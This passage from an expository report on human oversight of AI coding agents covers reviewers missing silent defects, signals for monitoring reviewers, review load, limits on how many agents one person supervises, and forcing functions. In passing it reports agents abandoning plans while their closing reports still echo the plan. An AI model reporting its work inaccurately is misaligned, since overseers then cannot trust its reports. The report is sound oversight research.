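| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 15 | 20 |
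| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 11 | 19 |
| Fixed the defect, including two cases by another route | 10 | 18 |

Participants left 43 defects unresolved. For 29 of them, nobody tested what could go wrong in that particular task. Of those 29, 6 got only the compulsory check and 23 got only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example. For another 5 defects, participants tested for the wrong problem, and for 5 more they had the evidence on the screen but misread it. They recognised the remaining 4 but did not manage to fix them.

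Programmers can easily keep asking an agent to check its own work without working out what remains untested. One participant mostly copied out the instructions and told the agent to handle edge cases, meaning unusual inputs. Another noticed that the supplied example didn't test whether the code treated capital and small letters alike, tried it, and saw the code fail.

Participants' confidence gave almost no warning that a defect remained. They rated their confidence at four or five out of five in 34 of the 43 tasks where it did. Average confidence in the first round was 4.30 when they had resolved the defect and 4.12 when they had not, and in the second round it was 4.22 and 3.94.

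Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, averaging 4.14 for resolved defects and 3.49 for the rest. Sixteen people resolved one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves almost a point more thorough on the one they resolved. But people who generally rated themselves highly had not generally checked more, so a rating is useful only when compared with the same person's other ratings. Participants also gave these ratings after finishing the task, so finding an error may have made them feel thorough.

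### Whether a visible failure makes people more careful

Several interviewees said that a failure made them start checking again. In the experiment, participants resolved 39 percent of the silent defects that came before a visible failure and 40 percent of those that came after one, so the visible failure had no lasting effect overall.

Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues think a failure may briefly revive people's attention and a single success may be enough to relax it again. They call the evidence suggestive because the second result comes from only six people.

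The 9 percent rate is another reason for caution. If attention had merely faded, the rate should have returned to about 39 percent. For the further drop to be real, a visible failure followed by a success would have to leave people much less careful than no failure at all. That is possible, but an unlucky result in a group of six seems more likely, although the difference did survive an adjustment for how hard each task was. The gap between 50 and 39 percent is probably a fairer measure of the effect of a visible failure, and it is small for so few tasks.

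Learning about errors they had missed may have helped participants more. The share of silent defects they resolved rose from 28 percent in the first round to 51 percent in the second, after they had seen their results. They made extra checks about as often as before, but targeted them better and better understood the results. One participant reported checking more thoroughly after failing a task that they had felt good about, because the failure suggested there might be a trap. Practice could also explain the improvement, because everyone saw their results and there was no comparison group. Average confidence on these tasks barely changed, from 4.17 to 4.09.

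### How experienced developers oversee agents

The experiment covered only the last stage of oversight, after the code has been written. In July and August 2025, Dhanorkar and Passi asked 17 developers about the whole process. Most had at least seven years of programming experience, and 12 worked for the same large technology company as the researchers. The developers described four kinds of oversight work.

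The first, called a priori control, takes place before the developer assigns a task. Developers list commands the agent must never run, or maintain a file of standing instructions about the project. Some spend a lot of time on this, while others keep the default settings. The second is co-planning, in which the developer and agent draft a plan together. Developers break the job into pieces small enough to test separately, and sometimes write the crucial lines themselves to show the agent what they want.

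Developers rarely monitored the agent in real time. The tasks were small and the agent finished them quickly, so a glance seemed enough. Developers noticed trouble through rough signs, such as an unusually long run. One developer had found that correcting an agent after it went wrong did not get it back on track, and preferred to stop it, rewrite the request and start again.

The developers talked most about post hoc review, the checking of finished work. How much they reviewed depended on the stakes. One read and approved every line of code that would go into a larger system, because colleagues would rely on that developer to know how it worked. Another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. Reviewing was hard because the developers had not written the code and understood it only superficially. One spent a long time working out how to change a font size. Whenever the agent fixed one thing,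 they felt they had to reread everything in case it had changed something else.

Earlier work, such as co-planning, can prevent defects that a reviewer would probably miss. For example, a developer who decides during co-planning that a refund must cancel an equal charge can use that rule as the test that exposes the billing error.

### When the shortcuts work

The developers relied on four shortcuts to get through their reviews. Dhanorkar and Passi see these as necessary adaptations to having more material than anyone can read, not as laziness. They did not measure how many errors each shortcut lets through, but we can say where each should work.

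One shortcut is to judge the agent's work by its plan. A plan is short, and reading it is a good way to catch a wrong approach before the agent builds on it. But reviewers learn much less from it about whether the agent carried it out correctly. The plan for the billing function could have said "subtract refunds" while the code ignored them. Agents also abandon plans, and Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that closing reports tended to resemble the plan most when the agent had abandoned it. Reviewing the plan is therefore a reasonable way to choose a method, but reviewers need to check separately that the agent followed it.

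Developers also treat passed tests as proof that the code is correct. One argued that nobody would need to read the code if people took full responsibility for the tests and the tests captured everything the customer wanted. That is reasonable for a small function with exact requirements, but the conditions are otherwise hard to meet. If the agent writes both the code and the tests, it can make the same mistake in both. For example, if the code ignores refunds, a test that expects refunds to make no difference will pass. Tests also check only the cases they cover, and in the experiment all the code with silent defects had passed its tests.

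Skimming the agent's code is quick and good at finding things that are missing or out of place, such as a file the agent should have changed or an unnecessary function. One developer had the agent diagram how data moved through a large set of changes, to check whether the main parts were connected properly. Skimming is poor at catching small errors, such as a "less than or equal to" sign that should be "less than". It works even less well when the developer only compares the code with the agent's explanation, because the two can agree and both be wrong.

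Finally, developers trust the agent more when the work is unfamiliar. One had released a feature written in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and finding that the lines "looked legit". This may be fine for a throwaway prototype, but when customers depend on the code, the person least able to find an error is relying most on the agent. In the experiment, less experienced programmers likewise missed more defects without being correspondingly less confident. Review by a colleague who knows the language would be a better safeguard than more reading by someone who doesn't.

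Another developer in this position gave the same request to two agents and was reassured when they agreed. This check helps if the agents' errors are independent. If each agent is wrong in 20 percent of cases, both will then be wrong in only 4 percent. But two agents can misread an ambiguous request in the same way, in which case their agreement gives no extra assurance.

### What review times, disagreements and questions reveal

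Mitchell and colleagues propose monitoring reviewers for signs that their reviews are getting shorter or take no longer for complex work, that they disagree less often, and that they ask no extra questions when the stakes rise. The experiment with silent defects allows a rough check of how well these signs would work.

Looking for evidence is the easiest to check. Suppose a monitor had flagged every silent-defect task in which the participant made no check beyond the compulsory one. It would have flagged six tasks, and in all six the defect remained. But it would have missed the other 37 unresolved defects, because those participants had all made extra checks. It would also have missed the improvement between the two rounds, when the share of defects resolved nearly doubled while the share of people making extra checks stayed at about 92 percent. Extra checks are therefore weak evidence that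 a defect has been resolved, though a complete lack of them is a good reason to worry. Mitchell and colleagues want to know whether people ask more questions when the stakes are higher. The experiment did not vary the stakes, but counting questions would have the same weakness.

Review time is more informative. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the silent defects they resolved and 5.8 minutes on the others. Some of that difference arises because anyone who finds a defect has to fix it and test the code again. Time also depends on the task. The billing task had the shortest average time, at 6.1 minutes, and the highest success rate, while the class-times task averaged 8.7 minutes and had the lowest success rate. A deployer who set one minimum time for all reviews would tend to flag as careless the reviews that were most often successful.

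Typing is a worse guide than time to whether a programmer resolves a defect. Participants spent 62 percent of the task not typing when they resolved a defect, and about 43 percent when they left it unresolved. They may have been reading and thinking, or waiting for the agent to make a correction. Either way, software that measures attention by activity would rate participants as less attentive when they resolved a defect.

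The rate at which reviewers disagree with an agent is also hard to interpret, because a fall could mean that the reviewer has stopped checking carefully or that the agent has improved. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that when someone's own first decision matches the AI's advice, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or reached the same answer independently. To tell why disagreement fell, a deployer would need to know what the reviewer thought before seeing the agent's work, or whether the work was right.

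### Response time and overreliance

Two larger experiments directly examined the link between speed and overreliance, which is how often people follow an AI's recommendation when it is wrong or second-best. In both, participants played doctors who chose medicines for sick aliens by solving logic puzzles. An AI recommended the best medicine 60 percent of the time, a second-best one 20 percent of the time and a wrong one 20 percent of the time.

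*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) found that people who relied too much on the AI also tended to answer faster. People who overrelied in the first half of a session usually did so in the second half too, so the habit would be worth detecting. But a visible timer also increased overreliance when the recommendation appeared together with the puzzle. In an earlier version of the experiment, people who had worked against the timer kept working faster after it was removed. A short review may therefore result from the employer's deadlines as much as from the reviewer's attitude.

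Hasty people overrely on AI more on average, but haste is not enough to identify who overrelies. Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2025), in *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making*, tried to sort 147 people into the half that overrelied more and the half that overrelied less. Response time and the rate of agreement with the AI were not very good predictors. The researchers then used "probe questions", puzzles in which they deliberately showed a wrong recommendation. Responses to two of these sorted people with 92 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing, and adding response time, agreement and personality did not improve the result. The 92 percent figure may be a little high, because the researchers measured overreliance over a period that included the probes.

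A probe is a planted test item, and it works where the other signs fail because the person who planted it knows the right answer. Easy puzzles worked better as probes than hard ones, since nearly anyone may rely on the AI when a problem is hard. The same would apply to code. Only 1 person in 12 caught the class-times defect, so missing it is weak evidence about a particular reviewer.

### Surveillance and gaming

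The results with programmers strengthen Mitchell and colleagues' own objection that behavioural monitoring is workplace surveillance. The signs that worked best compared a person with their own usual behaviour, so a deployer using them would have to keep a history of how each named employee reviews code.

An employer would learn almost nothing about its staff's code reviews by collecting more intrusive data about their bodies. Dissanayake and colleagues had participants wear smart glasses that tracked their gaze and a watch that measured heart activity and breathing. Across all participants, people's eyes came to rest about 147 times a minute when they resolved a silent defect and 167 times when they missed one. Among the 16 people who did both, the pattern reversed. The watch's readings did not differ reliably between correct code, silent defects and visible failures, or between resolved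 and unresolved defects. They mostly showed people calming down during the session. The pulse data from the glasses were too noisy to use.

The other objection, that people will game the measures, applies to more than review times. A reviewer can reach a respectable rate of disagreement by rejecting a few harmless requests. Requests for evidence may be the easiest to fake, because a reviewer can ask the agent to check its own code and ignore the answer. Participants in the experiment made general checks like this without meaning to deceive anyone. A deployer who rewarded such checks would encourage the habit that let most of the defects through.

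These objections apply most strongly to using the signs to score individuals. A deployer could instead look at a whole team's figures and treat a sudden fall in review time as a reason to ask about deadlines or workload. It could also show each reviewer's figures only to that reviewer, who would then have little reason to fake them. Someone who had just approved a complex change in half the usual time would get a prompt to look again.

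## Reviewing agents' work in volume

Reviews can also get shorter because there are more of them. A team that adopts agents produces more code with the same number of reviewers.

Most software teams review code one pull request at a time. Colleagues read the proposed changes, ask for corrections, and then merge the changes into the shared main version. If a merged change causes problems, somebody can submit a revert, a pull request that undoes it.

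### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a business software company with several hundred engineers from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told staff to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year, and the company put no limit on their use of AI coding tools. The study used records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests.

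The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. AI tools did not cause all of this increase. He et al. compared developers with their coworkers in the same months, and their main estimate was that AI increased pull requests by a factor of 1.46. Reviewers still had to handle the whole increase. Because the number of active developers also grew, the company's total pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1. The number of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled.

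| Share of pull requests | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| A review by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |

The change is larger in absolute numbers. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were 310 by the end, and the number that got no human review rose ninefold, from about 11 to about 99. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while silent approvals per reviewer roughly doubled. A silent approval can follow a careful reading, so these figures don't prove that people stopped reading. But they suggest that each person could review only a limited number of pull requests in detail, and that people left the extra ones to software or approved them quickly.

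Reviewers approved AI-written code no more readily than other code. Pull requests with the company's AI label took about 20 percent longer from first human review to merging than others by the same author in the same month, after adjustment for size, and received about 9 percent more comments. They were just as likely to get a human review, so the decline in human review seems to have affected all code. By the end, about 90 percent of pull requests had the label anyway.

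Delays in detailed review eased by 2026 but did not return to their earlier level. Before the rise in volume, the slowest tenth of pull requests that received review comments took more than about 63 hours from first commit to merging. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. The company's overall figures improved that year because more pull requests skipped detailed review, some of them through automatic approval.

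### Half the time for each request

Suppose a reviewer gets 50 pull requests a week and spends 30 minutes on each, which takes 25 hours. If the volume rises to 2.09 times that, the reviewer gets about 104 requests and has about 14 minutes for each in the same 25 hours. Spending 30 minutes on each would take about 52 hours.

The pull requests also got longer. At the company in He and colleagues' study, the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. If the reviewer's requests grew in the same way, the time per changed line would fall from 51 seconds to 14.

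The reviewer can spend less time on each request or read only about half of them properly. Managers who set only an output target leave that choice to the reviewer with the longest queue. The company in He and colleagues' study did some of both, reviewing a smaller share of its code and commenting on less of what it reviewed.

### Whether flat revert rates mean that quality held

The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91 to 85 percent, and the share that were reverts also fell slightly. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but say they cannot rule out other harms.

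The merge rate is a kind of approval rate and has the same weakness as the 97 percent approval rate in Claude Code. Reverts are better evidence because they happen after the merge, but somebody has to notice the fault, trace it to a change and decide to undo it. A billing function that ignores refunds could run for months before anyone complained. The share of AI-authored pull requests rose fastest after November 2025, so much of the AI-authored code was less than six months old when the data ended.

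Developers can also repair a bad change instead of reverting it. He and colleagues estimate that bug-fix pull requests per developer rose 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. Without the company's issue tracker, they couldn't tell whether the extra fixes dealt with old faults or new ones. In the week after merging their AI-labelled code, developers opened a bug fix in the same repository (a project's store of code) 5.3 percentage points more often than after other merges, but they also opened a new feature 4.8 points more often. The developers therefore seem to have been doing more work overall rather than fixing worse code, although the comparison misses faults that a colleague repaired or that took more than a week to appear.

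Reverts per developer rose 1.4-fold even though a smaller share of changes was reverted, so looking only at the share would miss the increase in bad changes to undo.

Still, if many obvious faults had been merged, they would have shown up in the reverts, and they did not. The AI reviewers may have caught them. Or the lost human reviews may not have been catching much, since people had approved half of all pull requests without comment even before the increase. To find out, the company could ask experienced engineers to re-examine random samples of code merged with and without human review, and count the defects in each group.

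### Public projects and the path to a release

Agents' code in public projects also gets little review, although the evidence is less clear. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by agents in popular repositories on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, and found no recorded review for 61 percent of them. Agents wrote 72 percent of the review comments. Maintainers may read code without recording a review, so 61 percent is an upper limit on the share that nobody checked.

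*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests with no sign of AI, and the rate for AI pull requests was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. This gap disappears when the results are weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people account for it. Among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell below 30 percent, or to 40 percent in a fixed set of active repositories. But this group's rate was only about 50 percent in early 2024, before agentic tools were in use, so agents cannot fully explain why it is low.

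A more worrying finding, from *On Autopilot?* (2026), is that when people worked with AI, projects approved contributions faster from those with little ownership of the code than from core members. Human-only work showed the opposite pattern. Outsiders are less likely to know what a change might break, so reviewers would ideally take longer over their contributions.

However, speed alone is ambiguous. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests merged faster on average than people's, the opposite of what He and colleagues found. One explanation it offers is that agents' requests may be narrower in scope. He and colleagues compared requests of similar size by the same author, which removes much of the difference in scope.

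Much of the extra code does not reach users as new releases. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers, matching each one who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer a year earlier. With all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, commits (saved bundles of changes) rose by 180 percent, the number of projects a developer worked on by 50 percent, and releases by 30 percent.

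Comparing the 180 percent rise in commits with the 30 percent rise in releases is slightly unfair, because only the commits figure includes autonomous agents. Eastwood notes in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers did not calculate an effect on releases for these agents, which cannot release software themselves. Without them, commits rose 140 percent, still far more than releases.

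Demirer and colleagues explain the gap by human bottlenecks. They estimate an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. For a single stage of work in which the two count equally (a simplification), this gives

output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3),

with both inputs starting at 1. Doubling the code while human effort stays the same raises output by 21 percent. Unlimited code would raise it by only 26 percent.

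Review is one of these bottlenecks, along with testing, deciding what to ship and launching it, and the estimate does not separate them. Releases also vary in size. A bottleneck at review helps oversight in one way, because code waiting for a reviewer can't harm anyone. The company that He and colleagues studied relieved its review bottleneck by sending less code through review.

### How many agents one person can supervise

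Research on robots offers a formula for the number of machines one person can handle, known as fan-out. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) credits it to Olsen and Goodrich, who proposed it in 2003:

agents per person = unattended running time ÷ attention time + 1.

If each agent can run unattended for 20 minutes and then needs 4 minutes of attention, a person can attend to five others while one runs, so they can oversee at most six agents. If each agent needs 10 minutes of attention, the limit is three.

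Measured values depend heavily on the task. In a search-and-rescue exercise, *Plan or not* (2014) put fan-out at 2.30 for robots that could plan and 1.66 for those that could not. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) describes earlier simulations in which the benefit of adding robots levelled off at about eight.

The formula assumes that the machines are alike, that each can wait its turn, and that the person does nothing else and loses no time switching between them. It also leaves no slack for demands that arrive unevenly, as real ones do, because someone with six agents in the first example is already busy every minute. If running and attention times vary randomly around the same averages (following exponential distributions), standard queueing theory gives an average wait of nearly six minutes before the person gets to each agent. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates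 that ten robots would occupy one operator for 9 to 31 percent of the time, depending on the task, but warns that such averages don't limit how many alerts can arrive at once. The wait matters most when the agent keeps working in the meantime.

Language-model agents cause deeper problems for the formula. "Unattended running time" means how long a person can safely ignore the machine, but logs show only how long it ran before it stopped or asked for help. An agent that runs for 20 minutes may have needed correction after three. For example, the agent that guessed a child's ticket price at the aquarium kept working after the guess.

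Attention time also varies, because a longer run leaves more to check. Suppose checking takes one minute for every five the agent works. A 20-minute run then needs 4 minutes of checking and a 60-minute run needs 12, so fan-out is 6 in both cases. A manager who assumes that the 60-minute run also needs only 4 minutes would calculate a fan-out of 16. Longer runs let a person supervise more agents only if checking time grows more slowly than run time.

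Switching between agents also takes time. *FleetScape* (2026), a study of drone supervision, counts the time to regain situation awareness as part of attention time, and puts it at about five seconds for tasks such as taking manual control. Drones in one fleet do similar jobs, but a developer's agents may each be working on something different, so a reviewer who turns from a billing function to a change in the customer database probably needs minutes to recall what the agent was supposed to do.

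### Fatigue from supervising several agents

The fan-out formula doesn't account for how long the person has been working. In *From One to Many* (2024), a study of people controlling robot swarms, participants found the task harder as the number of active robots rose, particularly in longer sessions.

In March 2026, Harvard Business Review published a Boston Consulting Group (BCG) survey of 1,488 full-time American employees of large companies. The researchers coined the term "AI brain fry" for mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools beyond one's cognitive capacity. HCAMag's *Too much AI causing 'brain fry' among employees* reports that 14 percent of those who used AI at work said they had experienced it. Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) reports that people who used several tools or oversaw several agents were most at risk.

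BCG's *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”* (2026), a notice about the article, states that the condition can increase errors, decision overload and the intention to quit. A survey is weak evidence for that causal claim. Employees with the most demanding jobs may be the ones who run several agents, and they might be tired without them. The definition of the condition also includes its cause, so respondents had to judge why they were exhausted as well as whether they were. ITPro reports that the researchers set up the survey after seeing complaints of burnout online, which is a sensible way to find a problem but may have shaped the questions.

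daily.dev's *'AI brain fry' affects employees managing too many agents*, a short summary, puts errors 39 percent higher among heavy users, but these were also self-reported. Tired people may make more mistakes, or just remember more of them. Productivity gains peaked at two AI tools and declined after three, according to the same summary. This doesn't establish a limit on agents, because someone with a chatbot, a transcription service and a translation tool uses three tools and may oversee no agents. Using AI to offload repetitive tasks was associated with 15 percent less burnout, so the kind of work people hand over may matter as much as the number of tools.

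Activity records avoid the problem of self-report. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) mentions an analysis of 164,000 workers by the monitoring company ActivTrak. After workers adopted AI tools, their time on email and messaging more than doubled, and their uninterrupted working time fell by 9 percent. This fits the idea that AI fragments attention, but the analysis didn't measure fatigue or the supervision of agents. To set a defensible limit on how many agents one person supervises, a deployer would have to randomly assign people to supervise, say, one, three or six agents for a full day, and count how many planted errors they catch in the morning and the afternoon.

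### What a deployer can change

He and his colleagues advise organisations to set targets for review coverage and depth alongside output, decide in advance which pull requests may go ahead without human review, and monitor which code people no longer read. The second recommendation amounts to limiting agents' autonomy according to risk.

The value of sorting requests by risk depends on how well the organisation can predict risk. Suppose a 30-minute review catches 80 percent of serious defects and a 14-minute review catches 50 percent. Giving all 104 requests 14 minutes catches half the defects. Giving 30 minutes to a random selection of just under half the requests, and no review to the rest, catches only about 38 percent. But if that group contains 80 percent of the serious defects, the reviewer catches 64 percent. With these invented rates, sorting is worthwhile only if more than about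 63 percent of the serious defects end up in the group that gets reviewed.

Whether a person or an AI wrote the code is a poor basis for choosing which changes get extra review. After several outages on its shopping site in March 2026, Amazon said that only one involved an AI tool and none involved AI-written code. In the incident involving the tool, an engineer followed bad advice that it had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Extra review of only AI-written code would have missed that error, but a rule based on what a change could damage might have caught it.

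Automated checks can reduce reviewers' work by running tests, scanning for known weaknesses or having an AI tool comment on the code first. Code that passes these checks can still be wrong.

Reviewing related changes in a batch saves time because the reviewer has to recall the context only once. If each check takes 2 minutes to recall the context and 2 minutes to read the change, five related changes take 12 minutes in a batch instead of 20 separately. The reviewer should still record a decision on each change, because a single "approve all" button would encourage habitual approval, as permission prompts do.

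Organisations can use the fan-out formula to set an initial cap on concurrent agents, with attention times measured on their own work and a generous margin for uneven demand. Capping unreviewed work may be simpler. If agents stop taking new tasks once ten pull requests are waiting, their output cannot get far ahead of what reviewers have checked, however many agents there are. Managers with an output target will dislike this limit because it makes the shortage of reviewers visible. They could move staff to the later stages of the work, as Demirer suggests in Eastwood's article.

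The rule that attracted most attention at Amazon was second sign-off, where another person must also approve a change, but whether Amazon adopted it is disputed. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that senior engineers would have to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Amazon says reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools are false. It does confirm that it introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems after a separate interruption at its cloud business. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* describes internal documents that set out a temporary regime of "controlled friction" for about 335 critical retail systems. Rogelberg and Roytburg wrote within days of the meeting about the outages, too early to know whether any of these measures reduced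 them.

In principle, a second reviewer helps a lot if the two people tend to miss different defects. But a second reviewer who can see the first approval may rely on it, and a first reviewer who expects a second may relax. Two reviews of all 104 requests would also leave only 7 minutes for each. Senior engineers have the least time to spare, so a second sign-off makes sense only for the few changes that could do the most damage.

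The measures can fit into the original 25 hours:

| Risk of the change | Requests a week | Review | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50 | Automated checks, and a 15-minute human audit of 4 chosen at random | 1 |
| Medium | 40 | One reviewer, in related batches, averaging 15 minutes each | 10 |
| High | 14 | Two reviewers, 30 minutes each | 14 |

The numbers are invented, and the plan has an obvious weakness, which is that nobody reads 46 of the low-risk changes each week. The audit would also be slow to reveal a problem among them. If 5 percent of the low-risk changes had a serious defect, auditing four a week would take about three months to reach a 93 percent chance of including at least one defective change, and the auditor would still have to spot the defect.

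## Experiments that make people think before they accept

A reviewer with plenty of time can still accept plausible work after only a glance. Cognitive forcing functions, one form of strategic friction, are steps that interrupt such quick judgements at the moment of decision. The idea comes from medicine, where a doctor might work through a checklist, pause before settling on a diagnosis, or have to rule out an alternative. The designer of an AI system can make people decide before they see its advice, make them wait for the advice, or let them choose whether to see it.

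### Fast and deliberate reasoning

The usual justification is dual-process theory, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman popularised in *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. It divides thinking into System 1, which is fast and automatic and relies on rules of thumb, and System 2, which is slow and takes effort. System 1 handles most daily decisions well enough, so people seldom make the effort to use System 2.

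*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) uses the theory to explain why people accept bad advice even from an AI that gives its reasons. People seem to form a general view of how competent the system is, and the mere presence of an explanation can improve that view. Designers assume instead that people will read each explanation and notice faulty reasoning. A forcing function is meant to get people to think about the case in front of them.

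People sometimes answer quickly and sometimes reason at length, and an expert's quick judgement is often good. Psychologists disagree about whether two separate systems are responsible or whether thinking just varies by degree. Designers don't need to settle this, because either way an experiment can measure whether an interruption leads people to accept less wrong advice. But the theory gives little help in choosing which interruption to use.

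### The meal experiment

Buçinca and colleagues showed people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in each meal with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. Participants chose each ingredient from a list of about ten. A simulated AI suggested what to swap and estimated the carbohydrates saved and the similarity in flavour. It was correct about 75 percent of the time. When it was wrong, it had overlooked the main source of carbohydrates, which participants could often see on the plate.

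The analysis covered 199 people hired through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. The experiment compared six conditions:

- No AI: participants chose alone.
- Explanation: the suggestion and its explanation appeared immediately.
- Uncertainty: the same, plus the AI's level of confidence when it was unsure.
- On demand: participants clicked a button if they wanted the suggestion.
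- Update: participants decided alone, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer.
- Wait: the suggestion appeared after 30 seconds.

The last three are forcing functions. They did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment does not show whether waiting is better than deciding first. The table combines these three into one group and the two conditions that showed advice immediately into another.

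| Result | No AI | Immediate advice | Forcing functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the main carbohydrate source when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice of what to remove | n/a | 64% | 48% |
| Found the main carbohydrate source, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Made the best swap, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |

Forcing functions reduced overreliance on the first choice by a quarter. But when the AI was wrong, people still did much worse with forcing functions than with no AI. For the whole swap, overreliance fell from 30 to 26 percent, which was not statistically significant. Overall performance did not improve.

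The averages suggest why. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions,

overall success = 0.25 × success when the AI is wrong + 0.75 × success when it is right.

With the table's figures for finding the carbohydrate source, this equation gives a success rate when the AI was right of about 72 percent with immediate advice and 67 percent with forcing functions. People who hesitated over bad advice seem to have rejected some good advice too. The five-point drop is inferred from rounded averages, and chance could account for some of it. If it is real, using forcing functions for every decision produces more right answers than immediate advice only when the AI is wrong more than about a fifth of the time.

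### Who benefited and who objected

The average ratings give only modest support to the trade-off Buçinca and colleagues report, in which people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. Participants found the forcing functions more complex (2.95 on a five-point scale, against 2.64 for immediate advice), but they didn't find the task harder, and their trust and liking were not significantly lower. The other evidence is that people who trusted and liked the system less did better when it was wrong. That correlation could appear under any design, since people who distrust a system are less likely to follow it.

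The researchers also measured need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking, and split participants at the median. Overreliance on the first choice fell from 77 to 57 percent among high scorers and from 50 to 37 percent among low scorers, but the second drop was not statistically significant. Only high scorers got significantly better at the whole swap when the AI was wrong. Buçinca and colleagues warn that forcing functions could therefore widen the gap between the two groups.

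The warning is reasonable, but the evidence for it is weak. When the AI was wrong, high scorers' success at finding the carbohydrate source rose from 8 to 29 percent, and low scorers' rose from 9 to 26 percent. A significant result in one group and a non-significant one in the other do not show that the groups differ.

Only the high scorers trusted and liked the forcing functions significantly less than immediate advice. The low scorers' ratings hardly changed. A developer who removes friction wherever users dislike it might therefore remove it for the users it helps most.

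### Extensions to language models

Later researchers have mostly tested new designs on new tasks, so we cannot tell from their results how well the size of the original effect replicates. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) review several of these studies. In one, Kazemitabaar and colleagues tested ways to keep beginners thinking while an AI wrote code for them. Having learners reason through the steps before they saw the full code was the most effective. Other designs withheld part of an explanation or contrasted the AI's choice with a plausible alternative.

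A related approach is the metacognitive prompt, which directs people's attention to their own thinking. *Enhancing Critical Thinking in Generative AI Search with Metacognitive Prompts* (Singh, Guan and Rieh, 2025) applies such prompts to AI search tools to make people think critically about both the topic and the AI's answer. It cites earlier research on web search, in which prompts helped people search systematically and evaluate the quality of sources. Those results are encouraging, but someone can search systematically and still believe a false answer. An AI tool also answers before the person has compared any sources, so prompting them to evaluate sources is harder than in web search.

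### Questions about an agent's plan

Ghosh and colleagues' own experiment is closer to overseeing an agent, because participants had to judge a plan. That means deciding whether the whole approach suits the job, which is harder than accepting or rejecting one ingredient.

The researchers recruited 214 people online for five writing tasks. In each task, an AI tool displayed a plan of four to six steps and a draft based on it. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, had produced the plans and drafts in advance, so everyone saw the same ones. Three of the five plans contained an error that carried over into the draft. The plan for analyzing product reviews had a wrong step, the plan for rewriting council minutes lacked a necessary step, and the plan for a news summary had irrelevant steps.

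Participants rated how ready the work was, went through one of four conditions, rated it again and wrote feedback.

| Condition | People | What they had to do before the second rating |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 60 | Click "Proceed" |
| Assumptions | 45 | Choose at least one step and identify what the AI had assumed, from a list or in their own words |
| What if | 50 | Choose the most critical step and consider what would happen if it changed or failed |
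| Both | 59 | Answer the assumptions question, then the what-if question |

The researchers counted it as overreliance when someone's feedback accepted faulty work. Overreliance was lowest with the assumptions question and highest with the what-if question, and this was the only significant difference between any two conditions. The effect size corresponds to a gap of at most about 19 percentage points. In this comparison, no design did significantly better than a "Proceed" button, so Ghosh and colleagues' conclusion that the assumptions question reduced overreliance most effectively is fair only as a ranking. The what-if question did slightly worse than the button, and asking both questions gave no measurable benefit.

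This comparison also treats each person's three verdicts on faulty work as independent. An appendix corrects for this and for differences between participants, but the order of the groups is reversed there. Adjusted accuracy over all five tasks is 33 percent with the assumptions question, 52 percent in the control group and 58 percent with the what-if question. Ghosh and colleagues call these figures consistent with the main results, but as written the two are inconsistent.

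The most likely explanation is that the adjusted model has its labels reversed, so that 33 percent is the share of wrong verdicts. The task results are also reversed, with participants less accurate on faulty work in the main results but more accurate on it in the appendix. If the labels are wrong, adjusted accuracy is higher with the assumptions question than in the control. But the appendix gives two tests of that comparison, one clearly significant (*p* = 0.002) and the other not (*p* = 0.33), so it remains unclear whether asking the question is better than doing nothing.

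### Trust, effort and the feeling of thinking critically

Ghosh and colleagues treat a changed readiness rating as a sign that someone has reconsidered how far to trust the AI. People who were asked the assumptions question changed their ratings more often than people in the control group, but the gap was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for individual differences. The measure also counts changes in both directions, so it would include someone who became more confident in a faulty plan.

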